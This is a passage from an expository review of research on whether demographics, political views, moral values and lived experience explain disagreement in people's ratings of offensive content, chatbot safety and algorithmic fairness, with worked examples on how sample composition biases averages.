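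Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) had more success with demographic traits. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, they predicted individual judgments of hate speech and toxicity from a long list of traits that included political ideology. On a scale from 0 to 1, their best model scored 0.73 for hate speech and 0.65 for toxicity. A model with a separate output for each rater but no traits scored 0.61 and 0.54. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that the 2023 experiment failed because it used one trait at a time and had too few ratings per person for its type of model.

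Both criticisms are reasonable, but the new result also has a weakness. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the test texts separate from the training texts, but they didn't separate the raters. By their counts, nearly all the raters in the hate speech test and about two thirds of those in the toxicity test also appeared in training. The long list of traits may therefore have identified individual raters again.

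Some results in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) fit that explanation less well. The paper's model sends each rating through specialised subnetworks according to the rater's traits. It outperformed the other models in every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset, where the overlap between training and test raters was only 40 percent. But it also received information about individual raters, so the traits may not explain all of its advantage. On the DICES safety ratings, which traits predicted only weakly, it did worse than an ordinary language model.

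These studies probably conflict partly because they asked people for different kinds of judgment. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) conclude that group differences show up most in socially charged tasks, such as judging toxicity, and are much less consistent in tasks such as comparing the meanings of words.

### Why a weak predictor can still bias an average

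The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from what is true of their group. Suppose 38 percent of one group and 22 percent of another call a chatbot's reply unsafe. The groups differ, but anyone who predicted that each member of the first group would call the reply unsafe would be wrong 62 percent of the time.

A trait that predicts individuals' answers poorly can still mark important differences between groups. If the two groups are equally large, 30 percent of the population calls the reply unsafe. Knowing a person's group doesn't change the best guess about their answer, which is "safe" for everyone and right 70 percent of the time. The trait explains only 3 percent of the variance in answers.

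Now suppose the first group makes up 80 percent of a sample instead of half. The share who call the reply unsafe will then be 34.8 percent, which is 4.8 points too high. The typical chance error in a random sample of 1,000 is only 1.4 points. If the company withdraws any reply that at least a third of people consider unsafe, it will withdraw this one by mistake because of the skewed sample.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They divide each person's answer into three parts: how people on average judge the text, how the person's demographic profile shifts that judgment, and a remainder specific to that person. Demographic traits can help predict the first two parts but not the remainder. If the remainders are independent and have variance σ², they add σ² to the squared error when predicting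 one person's answer, but only σ²/*n* when predicting the average answer of *n* people. Averaging does not shrink the shift that members of a group share.

Some of the variation that demographic traits don't explain comes from raters' own inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time across four tasks. No trait could predict those reversals, and they should largely cancel out over many people.

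To test their account, Wang and colleagues had language models predict ratings from DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE, with and without the raters' traits. When they simply prompted the models, adding the traits raised accuracy for individuals from 0.587 to at most 0.589. The squared error for the average answer within a demographic group fell from 0.263 to 0.230. When the model also reasoned about how the traits might matter, the error for the average of all raters fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

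The improvement for the whole population is weaker evidence of group differences than it appears. Part of it arose because including the traits made the models predict more disagreement among raters. Without the traits, the models predicted that fewer than a tenth of raters would object to a text in 37 percent of cases, but this was true of only 17 percent of the texts. With the traits, they made this prediction in about 26 percent of cases. The traits also gave the models some information about the groups themselves, but the models predicted how a group would respond to a particular text only slightly better than chance.

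Someone designing a sample can learn more from how much of the disagreement over each text the traits explain. Wang and colleagues calculated that no single demographic trait explained more than 1.7 percent of it in DICES, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN or 6.2 percent in D3CODE, whose raters live in several countries. The table converts these maximums into gaps between two groups of equal size, for a question on which the population is evenly split, and gives the error when one group is overrepresented in the sample.

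| Dataset | Largest share of disagreement that one trait explains | Equivalent gap between two groups | Error if one group is 60% of the sample | Error if one group is 80% of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1.7% | 13 points | 1.3 points | 3.9 points |
| POPQUORN | 2.6% | 16 points | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| D3CODE | 6.2% | 25 points | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |

The last row is close to the earlier example of fans and sceptics. The gaps in the table are rough equivalents because some traits have more than two categories. The percentages also summarise many texts, so the groups may agree on most conversations and disagree sharply over a few, as they did over the lynching tree.

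These errors are small when a sample is only slightly unbalanced. In the study by Ali and colleagues, 50 percent of participants were women and 47 percent were men, so a gender gap of 5 points could hardly have affected the average. But 44 percent were between 18 and 30 and only 4 percent were over 60, so on a question where younger and older people disagree, the sample's average could be far from the population's.

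Correcting the mix of groups in a sample does not make the estimate for each group reliable. If 38 percent of a group would call a reply unsafe, the share among ten randomly chosen members has a standard error of 15 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between the two groups in the example. If a citizens' assembly reserves two or three seats for a small minority, treating those members' views as the minority's view would be the ecological fallacy again.

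Most disagreement also remains among people who share demographic traits. In the three datasets Wang and colleagues used, two raters gave the same verdict on a text 63 to 71 percent of the time, and belonging to the same demographic group raised that figure by at most 3.1 percentage points. People of the same age, sex and education can therefore differ almost as much as people picked at random, so demographic quotas may correct little of the bias from self-selection.

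## Do political views, values and moral foundations explain more?

People of the same age, sex and education may disagree partly because of their politics or values. They may vote differently, or one may care more about free speech and another about protecting people from insults. Several research teams have tested whether political views and values explain more of the disagreement.

### Beliefs about speech and race

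In an early comparison, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swearwords but no slurs, and five were in African American English without swearwords. The raters also gave their gender, race and political leaning, and answered questions about seven attitudes, such as how harmful they thought hate speech was.

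The table shows how much each trait explains of the variation in people's average ratings of the anti-Black posts. The figures are squared correlations, or the equivalent for gender and race.

| Trait of the rater | Offensiveness ratings | Racism ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities | 26% | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 20% | 28% |
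| Political leaning | 14% | 19% |
| Traditionalism | 4% | 6% |
| Gender | 2% | 3% |
| Race (Black or White) | 1% | no clear difference |

Political leaning explained about six times as much of the variation in ratings as gender did. The shares in the rows overlap and can't be added together, because conservatives also tended to score differently on the attitude scales. The shares are also higher than they would be for single posts, because averaging five ratings evens out a rater's slips. Race explained little partly because only 13 percent of the raters were Black. Black raters rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and White raters rated it at 3.59.

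People who deny that racial inequality exists are unlikely to call a post racist. This belief is the strongest predictor of the ratings, but it is close to the judgment it predicts, and no census office publishes figures for it. Political leaning predicts less but is much easier to match. In this sample, 59 percent of the raters were liberal and 29 percent conservative, so the American public would probably have found the anti-Black posts less offensive than these raters did.

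The direction of the political difference depended on the post. Conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals to the anti-Black posts, but higher ratings to the posts with swearwords and to those in African American English. A sample with too many conservatives could therefore make a chatbot's rule on racist jokes more lenient and its rule on swearing stricter. Averaging the ratings over all 15 posts might hide both effects.

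In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each. Beliefs about racism and about the harm of hate speech still predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts, but political leaning, gender and race no longer clearly did. With so few raters per post, the study could easily have missed a moderate political difference.

### Party, ideology and views on AI

AI is a newer political issue than race and offensive speech, which American parties have fought over for decades. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, then used a regression to estimate the effect of each trait with the others held constant. Participants also chose between pairs of imaginary regulations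 whose features the researchers varied at random. They chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first.

The table compares the political and demographic differences in these answers. Its last row comes from a poll of Americans by the survey firm Verasight, which compared groups without holding other traits constant.

| Question | Political difference | Demographic difference |
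|---|---|---|
| Does AI require regulation? (1 to 7) | No significant difference by ideology | 0.66 higher for high than for low education; 0.60 higher for people over 65 than for those under 35 |
| How much more often does safety win over innovation? | No clear difference between left and right | 8.5 points less among highly educated, high-income professionals and managers than among people with none of these traits |
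| Will AI improve daily life? | Republicans 53%, Democrats 48% | Men 57%, women 45% |

Demographic traits explained answers to all three questions better than politics did, but failing to match a sample on them would cause only modest errors. For example, if a sample had 20 percentage points too many highly educated people and 20 too few with little education, its average support for regulation would be about 0.13 points too high on the seven-point scale.

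Correcting such an imbalance can make estimates much less precise. People with little education made up 3 percent of the British sample, and the survey firm gave some participants more than 16 times the average weight. By the usual approximation, the weights made the 2,029 British answers about as precise as 440 unweighted ones.

Specific attitudes predicted people's preferences about governing AI, but general ideology did not. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety to innovation more strongly. People who favoured international cooperation wanted international rules for AI, while nationalists showed almost no preference. But Lundgren and Tallberg combined seven countries when they tested ideology, and "left" and "right" don't mean the same thing in China as in Brazil. A political divide within one country could therefore disappear in the combined figures.

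In the United States, the size of the partisan divide over AI depends on the question. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, although the parties differed on regulation. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that half of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans. Among local officials, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found a strong relationship between party and views on AI policy in 2022 and 2023, but few demographic differences. Officials probably follow party positions more closely than most voters do.

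None of these surveys asked how a chatbot should answer. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) came closer with a March 2024 survey of about 3,500 Americans and Germans, which asked how important certain features were to them when choosing an AI service. Left-leaning people cared more than conservatives about accuracy, measures against harmful content and reducing bias. So did supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens, compared with supporters of other parties. On a seven-point scale, women rated measures against harmful content 0.51 points more important than men did, and reducing bias 0.34 points more important.

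People who strongly supported free speech also wanted slightly more protection against harmful AI output. In earlier research on social media, such people had often opposed moderation, so an organiser who chose dimensions by analogy with social media would have expected the opposite result. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the public may not regard a machine's output as speech.

A company therefore has good reason to match its sample to the population on party affiliation when its rules concern race, elections or other issues that divide the parties. For rules about AI in general, there is little evidence in the surveys for matching on left-right ideology, and matching on concern about AI looks more useful.

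### Values inferred from past answers

Party is a crude summary of what a person values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to get a finer summary from the person's own ratings of texts. They split each person's ratings into two sets and gave the first to a language model, along with the texts rated in it. The model wrote a *value profile*, a short description of values that would explain those ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language or a strong reaction to negativity.

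A second language model received the profile and a text from the other set and estimated how likely the person was to give each possible answer. The researchers trained this model on half the raters and tested it on the other half.

To score a prediction, they took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to the person's actual answer. This number, the *loss*, is small when the model was confident and right. Suppose a woman rated a reply as unsafe. A model that knew nothing about her gave this answer a probability of 0.5, so its loss was 0.69. With her profile, the probability rose to 0.6 and the loss fell to 0.51. The average drop over all the test ratings is the *usable information* in the profiles:

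usable information = average loss without information about the rater − average loss with it

Sorensen and colleagues also calculated this drop for a model that received the raters' demographic traits, and for one that read their original ratings instead of a summary. The traits added little in four of the five datasets that recorded them. The exception was OpinionQA, in which about 10,000 Americans answered 77 questions from an opinion poll. They attribute the exception to political affiliation, which they counted as a demographic trait. The OpinionQA result is therefore better evidence for matching on politics than on age or sex.

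The value profiles kept more than 70 percent of the usable information in the original ratings in each of the four large datasets. One of these, ValuePrism, has no human raters, so the researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as a person. In the datasets with demographic traits, the profiles were more informative than the traits in all but OpinionQA. Giving the model both profiles and traits usually worked best.

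The researchers then checked whether people fall into a few types. They searched 100 profiles for the small set that gave the lowest total loss when each rater received the best-fitting profile in it. Two profiles kept 60 percent of the usable information in DICES (the chatbot safety ratings) and 51 percent in OpinionQA. Eight profiles did about as well as a separate profile for each rater.

In OpinionQA, the groups largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the model was not given anyone's politics. In DICES, one profile described people who are hard to offend and the other described people who are easy to offend. With four profiles, the groups had nearly the same demographic mix. Demographic quotas would therefore do little to correct a surplus of easily offended people.

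### Why a company cannot simply match on profiles

The comparison with demographic traits favors profiles, because a profile is built from a person's answers to the same task that the model then has to predict. If a man has called 20 chatbot replies unsafe, describing him as easily offended will help predict his answer to the next one, though the description may have little to do with his deeper values. The profile works much like the ID numbers in the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, which also let a model learn how strict each rater was.

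A quota, by contrast, requires a trait that the company can measure before it selects anyone, and a figure for how common that trait is in the population. Nobody knows what share of the public would fit a DICES profile of easily offended raters. To find out, the company would have to give the same rating task to a good random sample, but it could then ask those people about its rules directly. Measuring the share would be worthwhile only if the company could reuse the figure for many later surveys.

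A trait with low usable information can also be unsafe to ignore, because a weak predictor of individuals can still bias an average. In the earlier example, where 38 percent of one group and 22 percent of an equally large group call a reply unsafe, knowing a person's group would reduce the average loss by only 0.015, from 0.611 to 0.596. The DICES data in this experiment came from 160 raters, so a gain that small would be easy to miss.

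A fairer test would measure people's values separately from their ratings. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) compared the values that 1,079 Americans held with the values they saw in social media posts. They studied 19 values, including achievement, tradition and humility. For eight of them, how strongly people held the value predicted how strongly they saw it in a post. Republicans gave higher ratings than other people for six values, and age mattered for only one. The result suggests that values can predict judgments even when researchers measure the two separately, although recognising a value in a post is a different task from deciding how a chatbot should behave.

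The same team also looked for a short set of questions that would capture how people differ. In a pilot, 51 people rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers picked the 25 questions that best reflected the raters' disagreements. Adding people's answers to these questions raised the correlation between a model's predictions and their ratings of other posts from 0.29 to 0.33. The gain is modest for 25 questions, which again came from the same task.

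### What people reveal about themselves

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of personal information: demographics, attitudes, experiences and relationships. The researchers took about 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 users from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They then searched 3.6 million other comments by the same users for the four kinds of information. For each verdict, they gave a model up to five of the user's comments from one category, choosing those most similar to the conflict.

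| Comments given to the model | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| Demographics | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Attitudes | 66.1 | 57.4 |
| Experiences | 66.7 | 56.1 |
| Relationships | 67.8 | 56.0 |
| Five most similar comments of any kind | 71.4 | 62.6 |

About 70 percent of the verdicts were "not in the wrong", so a model that always predicted that verdict would have been more accurate than predictions based on any of the four categories. The *F1 score* gives equal weight to both verdicts, and such a model would score only about 41. By this measure, demographics scored highest, followed by attitudes.

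That ranking is the reverse of what the studies of politics and value profiles would suggest, but the categories were very broad. "Demographics" included any statement of identity, such as being an omnivore or happily married, and the model received such statements more often than statements of age or gender. "Attitudes" included any opinion that began with words like "I think", such as "I think driving is scary". The researchers checked 100 comments from each category and found that 17 about attitudes were not clear self-disclosures, compared with 9 about demographics. Users also had fewer comments about experiences and relationships, which put those categories at a disadvantage.

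The last row of the table shows that comments on similar conflicts helped more than any category did, and three quarters of those comments belonged to no category. As with the value profiles, the best guide to a person's judgment was what that person had said about similar cases.

### Moral foundations and offensive language

Moral Foundations Theory describes values that researchers can measure in advance. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns but give them different weight. The second version of its questionnaire, the MFQ-2, contains 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". Each person gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of six scales.

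*Care* means sparing others physical and emotional harm. *Equality* means equal treatment and equal outcomes, and *Proportionality* means rewarding people according to their merit or contribution. *Loyalty* means cooperating with one's own group against others, *Authority* means respecting legitimate leaders and traditions, and *Purity* means avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries each rate 40 items in English, mostly social media comments, and then complete this questionnaire. This is the D3CODE dataset, which Maurer and colleagues later reanalysed. On a scale from 0 to 4, average offensiveness was highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). It was lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries that the researchers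 call the Sinosphere. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender or social status.

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions. The estimates for the two relevant moral scales are small, which suggests that moral values don't explain most of the individual variance. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the increase was 0.05 points.

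Care would explain only about 3 percent of the variance between individuals even if people typically differed from their country's average Care score by a full point, which is a generous assumption on a five-point scale. A sample whose average Care score was 0.3 points too high would overstate average offensiveness by about 0.04 points. By comparison, replacing a fifth of a sample from Oceania with people from the Arab countries would raise average offensiveness by 0.08 points. As with demographic traits, the difference could be larger for particular kinds of comment.

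### How much of the regional difference runs through values?

*Mediation analysis* estimates how much of the relationship between two variables operates through a third. Suppose people in one region score half a point higher on Care than people in another, and each extra point on Care goes with ratings 0.14 points higher. Care would then account for 0.5 × 0.14, or 0.07 points, of the gap in ratings between the two regions.

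Davani and colleagues tested the six scales one at a time and found that Care and Purity significantly mediated the regional differences. The estimated effects were 0.034 points for Care and 0.007 for Purity, compared with a gap of 0.39 between the highest and lowest regions. Each estimate is a single figure for eight regions, which makes it hard to interpret, but both effects appear to account for a small part of the regional differences.

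The analysis also can't show that moral concerns caused the ratings. Although the statistic is called "causal", it measures a cause only if nothing else influences both the moral score and the ratings. Religious upbringing might well influence both, as might a habit of choosing the high end of any scale. Participants rated the comments before filling in the questionnaire, so reading a series of insults may have changed how strongly they agreed that people should comfort one another.

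Causation matters less for a company that only wants to match its sample, because a trait just has to be related to both participation and answers. But that relationship has to hold for the company's own participants and questions, and one that arises from the order of the tasks may not.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) checked whether moral profiles group people better than geography does. It sorted participants into six clusters with similar moral scores, then divided the agreement within each cluster by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that the members share a distinct view. The highest ratio, 1.46, belonged to a moral cluster with low scores on all the scales. But that cluster was the only one of the six with a ratio significantly above 1, compared with six of the eight regions. Overall, region grouped people better than moral profile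 did, although agreement was low within all the groups.

A much smaller study shows how moral differences can cancel out in an average. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) asked 57 students, activists and researchers, most of them Italian, to judge YouTube comments about scandals involving six celebrities. They used an older version of the moral questionnaire to split the raters into a group of 16, who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and a group of 41, who gave less. Both groups gave the comments the same average unacceptability score, 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the group of 16 found comments about Ellen DeGeneres less acceptable than the others did (2.27 against 2.05) and comments about Lizzo slightly more acceptable.

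Moral scores in this study were not significantly related to gender or age, so demographic quotas would not have balanced them. The differences between celebrities are less certain because Lo and colleagues tested them by comparing all the ratings in each group, although each person had rated about 210 comments. A few unusual people among the 16 raters could have produced the pattern.

### Does the questionnaire mean the same thing everywhere?

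Researchers can use a questionnaire to compare values across countries only if people with the same level of concern give the same answers wherever they live, a property psychologists call *measurement invariance*. Davani and colleagues chose the MFQ-2 because its developers had tested it in many cultures. That is a good reason to prefer it to the older version, but Davani and colleagues' own results give some reason for caution.

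Members of one of the six moral clusters agreed most with the statements on every scale, and most of them came from the Indian region, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. Members of another cluster agreed least on most scales and came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere. The first group may care more about all six foundations, including pairs that can conflict, such as Equality and Proportionality. But they may also be more inclined to agree with any statement.

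Lundgren and Tallberg had a similar problem when Chinese participants rated every kind of AI regulation higher than participants elsewhere did. They thought this probably reflected a difference in how people answer survey questions, so they relied mainly on questions that asked people to choose between two proposals. A researcher using the MFQ-2 could subtract each person's average across the six scales from their score on each scale. That would remove a general tendency to agree, but also any real difference in how much people care about morality as a whole.

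Higher scores on Care and Purity went with higher offensiveness ratings in most regions, but with lower ones in the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues attribute this to unusual data from China, where participants rated far fewer comments as offensive than participants elsewhere. Without China, the estimated mediation rose to 0.043 points for Care and 0.015 for Purity. The Chinese participants may have understood the statements differently or judged English comments by other standards, but these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

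The researchers ran the whole study in English, which avoided translation errors but meant they could recruit only people who reported being fluent. Fluent English speakers in Egypt or Vietnam may hold quite different values from their neighbours, so their average scores are poor quota targets for those countries. A company that recruits within a single country avoids most of these comparison problems, but it still needs to know how that country's population would score, and it has to ask every candidate 36 more questions before choosing the sample.

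## What do lived experience and being affected add?

People who vote the same way may differ in whether they have sat through a bail hearing. If that experience changes what people think courts should do with algorithms, a sample that matches the public on politics can still produce the wrong norm. It may also leave out people whom the norm will affect.

### Eight facts about a defendant

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) compares demographic traits, political views and lived experience in one survey. The paper first appeared in 2020, but its current version reports a survey from December 2021. The 329 American participants read about a program that helps Florida judges decide which defendants to release on bail before trial. The researchers modelled the program on COMPAS, which some American courts use to estimate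 whether a defendant will reoffend.

Participants rated whether it was fair for the program to use each of eight facts about a defendant, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three facts concerned the defendant's adult record and current case: the number of prior offences, the description of the charge and its degree. Two concerned offences the defendant committed as a minor, one covering felonies and the other less serious misdemeanours. The others were age, gender and race.

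The average rating was 4.06. Each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative" added 0.236 points, so the two ends were almost a point apart. Age, gender, race and education made no clear difference to the average. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also cite a larger study by Michele Albach and James Wright of six kinds of decision, from bail to unemployment aid. In that study, only 21 of 4,536 possible relationships with gender, race or education were significant.

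Participants also reported whether they had heard of the scenario before, whether they or anyone close to them worked in law, and whether they had ever attended a bail hearing or served on a jury. None of these experiences clearly affected the average rating over all eight facts, but people who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than other participants did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. The gap for felonies is as large as the gap between people a little more than two steps apart on the political scale.

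Only about 48 people had attended a hearing, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent range for felonies is 0.3 to 1.3 points. The researchers estimated 80 differences, ten traits for each of eight facts, and neither of these two would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The survey was even less informative about rarer experiences. It had only a 65 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between people who worked in law and everyone else, so the lack of a clear result is weak evidence that the groups don't differ.

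Even if the gap is real, attending a hearing may not have caused it, because people who attend bail hearings probably differed from others beforehand. The survey asked only "Have you ever attended a bail hearing?", so the 48 who said yes could have been defendants, relatives, victims or people who worked there, and these groups may well disagree.

How much these differences matter also depends on the aggregation rule. Liberals gave lower ratings than conservatives, but all the political groups ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order. If a court allowed the program to use only the three facts rated fairest, it would get almost the same list from any group, but the lists might differ more if it allowed every fact with an average rating above 4.

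Bail is a common test case in this field. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how fair people think algorithms are. Eleven concerned criminal justice and 23 took place in the United States, so it is unclear how far the findings extend to other decisions or countries.

### Proportional inclusion and a reserved voice

The sample was 51 percent liberal, 24 percent moderate and 25 percent conservative. The researchers' benchmark for the American public was 33, 34 and 29 percent. They did not calculate how a different sample would have changed the ratings, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. The table gives the estimated change in points on the seven-point scale. The calculation places liberals at 0.5, moderates at 2 and conservatives at 3.5 on the political scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and leaves all other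 traits unchanged.

| Change to the sample | Average of all eight facts | Juvenile felonies |
|---|---|---|
| Match the public's politics | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Leave out everyone who has attended a bail hearing | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Give half the places to people who have attended one | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Ask only people who have attended one | −0.22 | −0.70 |

Changes of about a tenth of a point would rarely alter a decision. The error formula implies that a small group can't move an average far unless its share of the sample is very wrong. Even leaving the group out would change the felony rating by only 0.12 points.

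The regression puts the whole sample's average for juvenile felonies at roughly 4.6, slightly on the "fair" side of the midpoint. If asking only people who have attended a hearing lowered that average by 0.70, it would fall to about 3.9, slightly on the "unfair" side.

A sample that includes people with lived experience in proportion to their numbers is meant to estimate what the public thinks. If the organiser reserves places for them or reports their answers separately, the organiser has already decided that their views should get more weight than their share of the population. Survey results can't settle whether that decision is right, although they can show how much difference it makes.

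Proportional inclusion requires knowing what share of the population has attended a bail hearing, which the census doesn't record. This survey can't provide that figure either, because the researchers deliberately recruited more people who had been to prison, served on a jury or been the victim of a crime. A rough guess would be enough, since assuming that 10 percent of adults had attended a hearing rather than 2 percent would change the estimate of the public's average felony rating by only 0.07 points. A reserved voice requires no population figure, but it does require enough people to give a reliable answer, and fewer than 15 percent of participants had attended a hearing even after the targeted recruiting.

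### Being a target and being a witness

Similar experiences can also affect people's judgments in opposite ways. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Of them, 29 percent had been the target of toxic content online and 77 percent had seen it aimed at someone else. With other traits held constant, having been a target multiplied the odds of calling a comment toxic by 1.48, while having been a witness multiplied them by 0.78.

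If half of the people with neither experience call a comment toxic, these odds imply that about 60 percent of people who have only been targets would do so, and about 44 percent of those who have only been witnesses. For people who have been both, the figure would be about 54 percent if neither effect changes the other. A quota for "experience of online harassment" would therefore mix people who are more sensitive than average with people who are less sensitive. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets sympathise with others who might be hurt, while witnesses compare each comment with worse ones they have seen.

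Experience was not the strongest predictor. By the same conversion, 62 percent of LGBTQ+ people would call the comment toxic, compared with half of otherwise similar people who are not LGBTQ+. Among people who say that religion is very important to them, 65 percent would, compared with half of otherwise similar people for whom it is unimportant. The LGBTQ+ figure comes from a model that takes past harassment into account. Perhaps people who know that such comments may be aimed at them next react strongly even if they have never been targets, which would be an effect of affected status and not of lived experience.

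Demographic quotas also would not give a sample the right number of past targets of harassment. Between 27 and 30 percent of adults under 35 had experienced harassment, compared with 20 to 24 percent of older adults. Raising the share of young people in a sample by 20 percentage points would raise the share of past targets by only one or two points.

Participants in the study answered the questions about harassment after rating the comments, so a person who had just called a dozen comments toxic may have been more likely to remember being harassed. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. An organiser who wants to use experience as a dimension should ask about it before the main task, preferably some time in advance.

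### Can other people answer for them?

Asking ordinary participants to imagine the position of affected people would be easier than recruiting those people. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested how well participants can do this. In February 2022 they asked 987 Americans whether a public servant or an AI program should decide on a welfare application. The AI program was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected more claims. Participants answered on a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program"). The sample matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity, and a fifth were claiming welfare.

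About half the participants answered for themselves. Among them, claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than others to let the AI decide. Leaving out claimants would have raised average willingness overall by about 1.2 points, and asking only claimants would have lowered it by about 4.7. As with bail, the choice between the public's view and the affected group's view matters more than the exact share of affected people in a public sample.

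The other half had to answer as if they belonged to the opposite group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. That is slightly more than the real gap between the groups, so imagining themselves as claimants brought them no closer, on average, to what claimants thought.

Dong and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit. They added a small bonus for every guess that came within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. The real gap between the groups was 5.7 points, so the bonus helped non-claimants close about a quarter of it at most. Claimants guessed non-claimants' answers to within a point.

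In the British survey, non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew any claimants or expected to claim soon did not make clearly better guesses than other non-claimants. Some of the effects may have been too small to detect, but an organiser shouldn't assume that a former claimant of one benefit can speak for current claimants of another.

People without a disability may likewise miss what offends disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), disabled people, non-disabled people and AI models rated the toxicity of comments about disability. Some of the largest disagreements between disabled raters and the models were over compliments. Disabled raters gave an average toxicity score of 9.67 to a comment that called autism a gift that makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Except for Llama's, the models' toxicity ratings did not differ significantly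 from those of non-disabled people. A panel without disabled members might therefore approve a chatbot's patronising praise because it sounds kind.

Disabled people also differ among themselves. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) compared how disabled people in India and the United States rated the same comments. The Indian raters gave the ableist comments an average toxicity score of 7.13, and the American raters gave them 6.55. Both groups strongly condemned a comment that called all disabled people defective. They differed more in how they reasoned. Indian participants sometimes took a comment as a sincere attempt to encourage, while Americans distinguished more clearly between what was toxic and what was ableist. A sample with only one disabled participant would not capture these differences.

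### Asking affected groups to write the rules

Ratings show how people judge the cases researchers have chosen, but affected people may also know of problems the researchers never thought of. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) had marginalised groups discuss chatbot replies at length and turned the discussions into rules. The 44 participants, all in the United States, met in eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023, with two groups each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

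The Google DeepMind researchers first asked specialists in online abuse to list the themes of attacks on each community. They used one chatbot to provoke another into replying on those themes, and picked replies that were neither clearly harmless nor clearly toxic. Participants rated the replies on their own, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, when someone complained that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote a rule that a chatbot should not be rude or judgmental. Outside specialists checked whether the rules reflected what participants had said.

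In one sample conversation, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot replies that after five years in industry, the engineer no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant objected that this reply could discourage someone from pursuing higher education. Participants wanted the chatbot to say that it couldn't judge the engineer's case and to point to someone who could.

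Bergman and colleagues compared the resulting 38 rules with the rules that developers had written for three chatbots of the time: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows how often each set's rules fell into four of the study's ten categories. Some rules fell into more than one.

| Category | Community rules | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
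| Be impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Be honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |

Groups that often suffer abuse wrote fewer rules against harm than developers did, and more rules about treating groups evenly and giving useful answers. But the researchers had removed the plainly toxic replies before anyone saw them, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against toxicity. Developers may also write rules mainly to prevent the worst failures.

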